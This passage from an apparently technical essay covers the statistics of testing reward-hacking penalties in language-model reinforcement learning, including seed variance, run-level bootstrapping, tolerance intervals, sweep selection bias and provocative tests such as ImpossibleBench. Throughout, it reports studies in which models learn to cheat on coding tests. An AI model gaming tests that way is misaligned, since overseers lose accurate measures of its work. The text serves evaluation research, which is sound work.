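A weight that passes in five new seeds could therefore still fail in nearly half of all future runs. Comparing two weights takes even more runs. With three seeds per weight, if three of the six runs were going to fail regardless of the weight, all three failures would fall under the same weight 10% of the time by chance. Distinguishing a weight that fails in 25% of runs from one that fails in 5%, with 80% power, takes about 46 seeds per weight. At 12 GPU-hours per run, the two weights would need about 1,100 GPU-hours, almost twice as many as the 50-run plan.

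Sampling more answers from each model would barely make the average more precise. If a quarter of runs cheat half the time and the rest never do, differences between runs give the average over ten runs a standard error of about 6.8 percentage points. With 1,130 independent answers from each model, the standard error from sampling is only about 0.2 points.

Measures of skill, such as accuracy, can vary much less between runs than violation rates do. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, accuracy varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points between three seeds for a 32-billion-parameter model, and by up to about 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model. A designer who sees such consistent accuracy may wrongly expect violation rates to be just as consistent.

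Skill can vary more than this, though. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and found that scores varied between runs by roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote. If the standard deviation between seeds were 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power would take about 16 seeds per setting, and detecting a 2-point gain would take nearly 100. These counts assume a bell-shaped spread, so they don't apply when some runs cheat heavily and others hardly at all.

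The split between clean and failed runs also depends on when training stops. *SimHack* (2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems and found that a model's initial tendency to cheat was not enough to predict when cheating would begin. The training recipe and chance also mattered, so *SimHack* predicts a distribution of starting times for each recipe instead of a single step. It reports that its simulator predicts this distribution better than five real runs of the recipe do. It also reports that sampling more rollouts per prompt makes cheating start sooner.

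If cheating has begun in four of ten runs by step 200, the other six may never cheat, or they may start later. Testers should record the step at which cheating began in each run that cheated, and the last step of each run that didn't. Without these records, they could mistake a penalty that only delays cheating for one that prevents it.

### A speed-up that reversed

Li and Shi saw this kind of variation when testing a credit for progress in theorem proving. In one pilot run, the agent learned 2.4 times as fast with the credit as with the outcome reward alone. When they reran the same configuration, the effect changed sign. The software that generated the rollouts had no fixed seed. The large model was also a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and training it at this scale tended to end in one of two different ways.

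With five seeds per configuration, the speed-up was about 1.6 times, averaged over only the runs that stayed stable. For the 30-billion-parameter model, runs with the outcome reward alone took an average of 8.5 iterations to reach 90% success, but that average covers only two of the five runs because the other three collapsed. All five runs with the credit stayed stable and took 5.4 iterations on average.

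Li and Shi report the collapses, and the credit's main benefit may well be reliability. But if collapse were unrelated to the credit, all three would still occur in outcome-only runs about 8% of the time. Li and Shi place their pilot among other reinforcement learning gains that failed to replicate, and cite Hochlehnert and colleagues' 2025 work on high variance between seeds.

Fixing the seed would not have solved the problem. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which tests a defense against reward hacking in a small simulated environment, notes that its software can produce different results even with the same seed. Even if runs were perfectly repeatable, repeating one would only reproduce the 2.4-fold speed-up, without showing whether another seed would reverse it.

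### Which unit to resample

Much of the current advice on reporting a handful of runs in reinforcement learning goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021). They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small subsets of the runs to see how much the result of a published comparison might have varied. The median score that papers usually reported was still uncertain with 50 runs, and most of those papers had used three or five.

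They recommend the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling. A program draws runs at random, putting each back before drawing the next, and recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

Agarwal and colleagues resample the runs separately for each game. This suits Atari because each score comes from an agent trained on that game alone. In language-model training, one model answers all the test problems, so a run that learns to cheat will probably cheat on many of them. Resampling runs separately for each problem would combine results from clean and cheating models into one simulated run, hiding the risk that a single run cheats on many problems.

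Take three runs with cheating rates of 0%, 0% and 45%, and suppose that each rate is the same on all 113 problems. Resampling separately for each problem gives an interval of roughly 13% to 17% for the average. Resampling whole runs gives 0% to 45%. Only the wider interval describes what could happen if the designer trained again. (To cover new problems too, each repetition should also draw a fresh set of problems and use it for every run.)

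Even that interval is too narrow. Agarwal and colleagues found this problem with bootstrap intervals from three runs, despite combining results from 26 games. If all three runs are clean, every resample is too, so the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%, while the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% for the share of runs that fail.

Treating each question as a separate data point can make weak evidence for a method look strong. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) trained a model that reads images and text, and its method gained 1.0 point on one seed and 0.7 on another. Pooling 21,342 records of individual questions gives a p-value of 0.00027, which is strong evidence that these particular trained models differ. But if the method made no difference, both seeds would still favour it a quarter of the time, and the paper calls its two seeds "variance indicators, not distributions".

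The December benchmark's significance tests have the same limitation. Wong and colleagues averaged the three seeds and ten answers for each problem, then compared settings across the 113 problems. One run that breaks out raises the average on most problems, so the difference between settings can be highly significant even if the next three runs would all be clean.

### Showing every run

The remedy for a misleading average is to print the individual results beside it. Suppose 12 runs at one penalty weight end with these violation rates, in percent:

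0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 44, 51, 58

The mean is 12.8%, but no model has a rate close to that. The median is 0.05%, which describes a typical run but hides the failures. It is more useful to report that three of 12 runs exceeded 1%, the worst reached 58%, and the data are compatible with between 5% and 57% of runs failing.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They proposed it for combining scores across many games, where one very easy or very hard game can dominate an ordinary mean. In this example it comes to 0.07% because it drops all three failed runs, but for a safety penalty the extreme runs are often the most important.

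Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the DQN algorithm on a simple navigation task, where about 5% of runs did very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these, and in their example, most of the usual confidence intervals then missed the true average. In other environments, some agents never learned to find the goal or learned to jump off a cliff immediately. Trimming such runs from the average would make the algorithm look more reliable than it is.

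They suggest *tolerance intervals*, which estimate the range that a given share of runs will fall into. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, a tolerance interval doesn't shrink towards a single point as runs accumulate, because the runs themselves differ. Its simplest form uses only the worst result. With 12 runs, a designer can be 95% confident that at least 78% of future runs will do no worse than the worst one so far. Raising that share to 90% takes 29 runs.

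When there are too many runs to list, a plot can show the share of runs that exceed each violation rate. This applies Agarwal and colleagues' *score distribution* to violations. They also urge researchers to publish the result of every run so that others can calculate whatever summary they need.

### The best weight in a sweep

A sweep adds another source of error, because the designer picks the weight that did best. Suppose a quarter of runs fail at each of five values of λ. With five seeds per weight, any given weight has a 24% chance of showing no failures, but there is a 74% chance that at least one of the five weights will show none. A designer who chooses that weight will probably report that the penalty is effective there, even though a quarter of runs at that weight would still fail.

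The same thing happens with task success. If five weights are equally good, and each is run with three seeds whose results have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest mean will be about 3.4 points too high on average. Patterson and colleagues call this *maximisation bias*. It grows with the number of settings, so testing more weights tends to raise the best score even if none of the added weights is better.

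Picking the best point in each run has a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues describe papers that reported the highest score reached during training instead of the final one. When they scored DER, an older algorithm, this way, it scored far above the published result of CURL, a newer algorithm that had used the same procedure. A designer who saves the model every 20 steps and keeps the version with the fewest violations should therefore treat that choice as part of the sweep.

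To guard against this, the designer can retest the chosen weight on new seeds and new tasks. In the example with five equally bad weights, the chosen weight has a 24% chance of passing five new seeds and a 4% chance of passing 11. New seeds alone would not reveal that a weight happens to suit the tasks used to choose it. If the chosen weight fails and the designer tests the runner-up, each further attempt is another chance for a weight to pass by luck.

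Patterson and colleagues point out that retesting measures the chosen setting fairly but doesn't show that it was the best one. If the sweep used few seeds, a better weight may have lost by chance. To measure that uncertainty, they suggest repeating the whole procedure many times, including the sweep. Few designers of language models could afford this, and most don't need to, because a safety penalty can meet the required limits for violations and task success without being the best in the grid.

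### Tests that provoke the violation

Testers need far fewer samples if they choose tasks that make violations more likely. Telling apart two models with violation rates of 0.1% and 0.05% takes about 47,000 samples per model, but only about 430 if the tasks raise those rates to 10% and 5%. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks, does this by giving a coding agent tests that contradict the task description, so that it can pass only by cheating.

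Provoking violations saves work only if it preserves the difference between the models. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. It trained two models on tasks that rewarded cheating, mixing in either ordinary chat or training on a written constitution. On the School of Reward Hacks test, both models cheated 37% of the time with chat mixed in, and 26% and 24% of the time with the constitution. On ImpossibleBench, they cheated at least as much with the constitution as with chat, so the result on one test would not have predicted the result on the other.

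The rates from such tests are also not estimates of how often a model will misbehave in deployment. If one deployment task in 1,000 resembled the test and the model cheated on 10% of those, they would add 0.01 percentage points to its overall rate. But researchers usually don't know that share, and the model may also cheat on tasks unlike the test. Uesato and colleagues could convert the results of their failure searches into ordinary failure rates because they knew how likely each starting position was, but researchers who write tempting tasks by hand don't know how likely each task is to occur in deployment.

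When a test designed to provoke violations finds none, the result also needs a comparison. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* observed no reward hacking in its runs with a learned overseer, but warns that an agent which fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Testers can check for this by measuring the same model's success on ordinary versions of the tasks, and by running the provocative version on a model trained without the penalty. If the unpenalised model cheats on most of the tasks and the penalised model cheats on none of 300, the penalty has probably worked on tasks of that kind.

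To estimate the natural rate of violations, testers still need a random sample of real or realistically simulated use, with enough human checking to measure the detector's errors. Tests designed to provoke violations can narrow the candidate reward weights first, so testers need the expensive sample for only one or two models.
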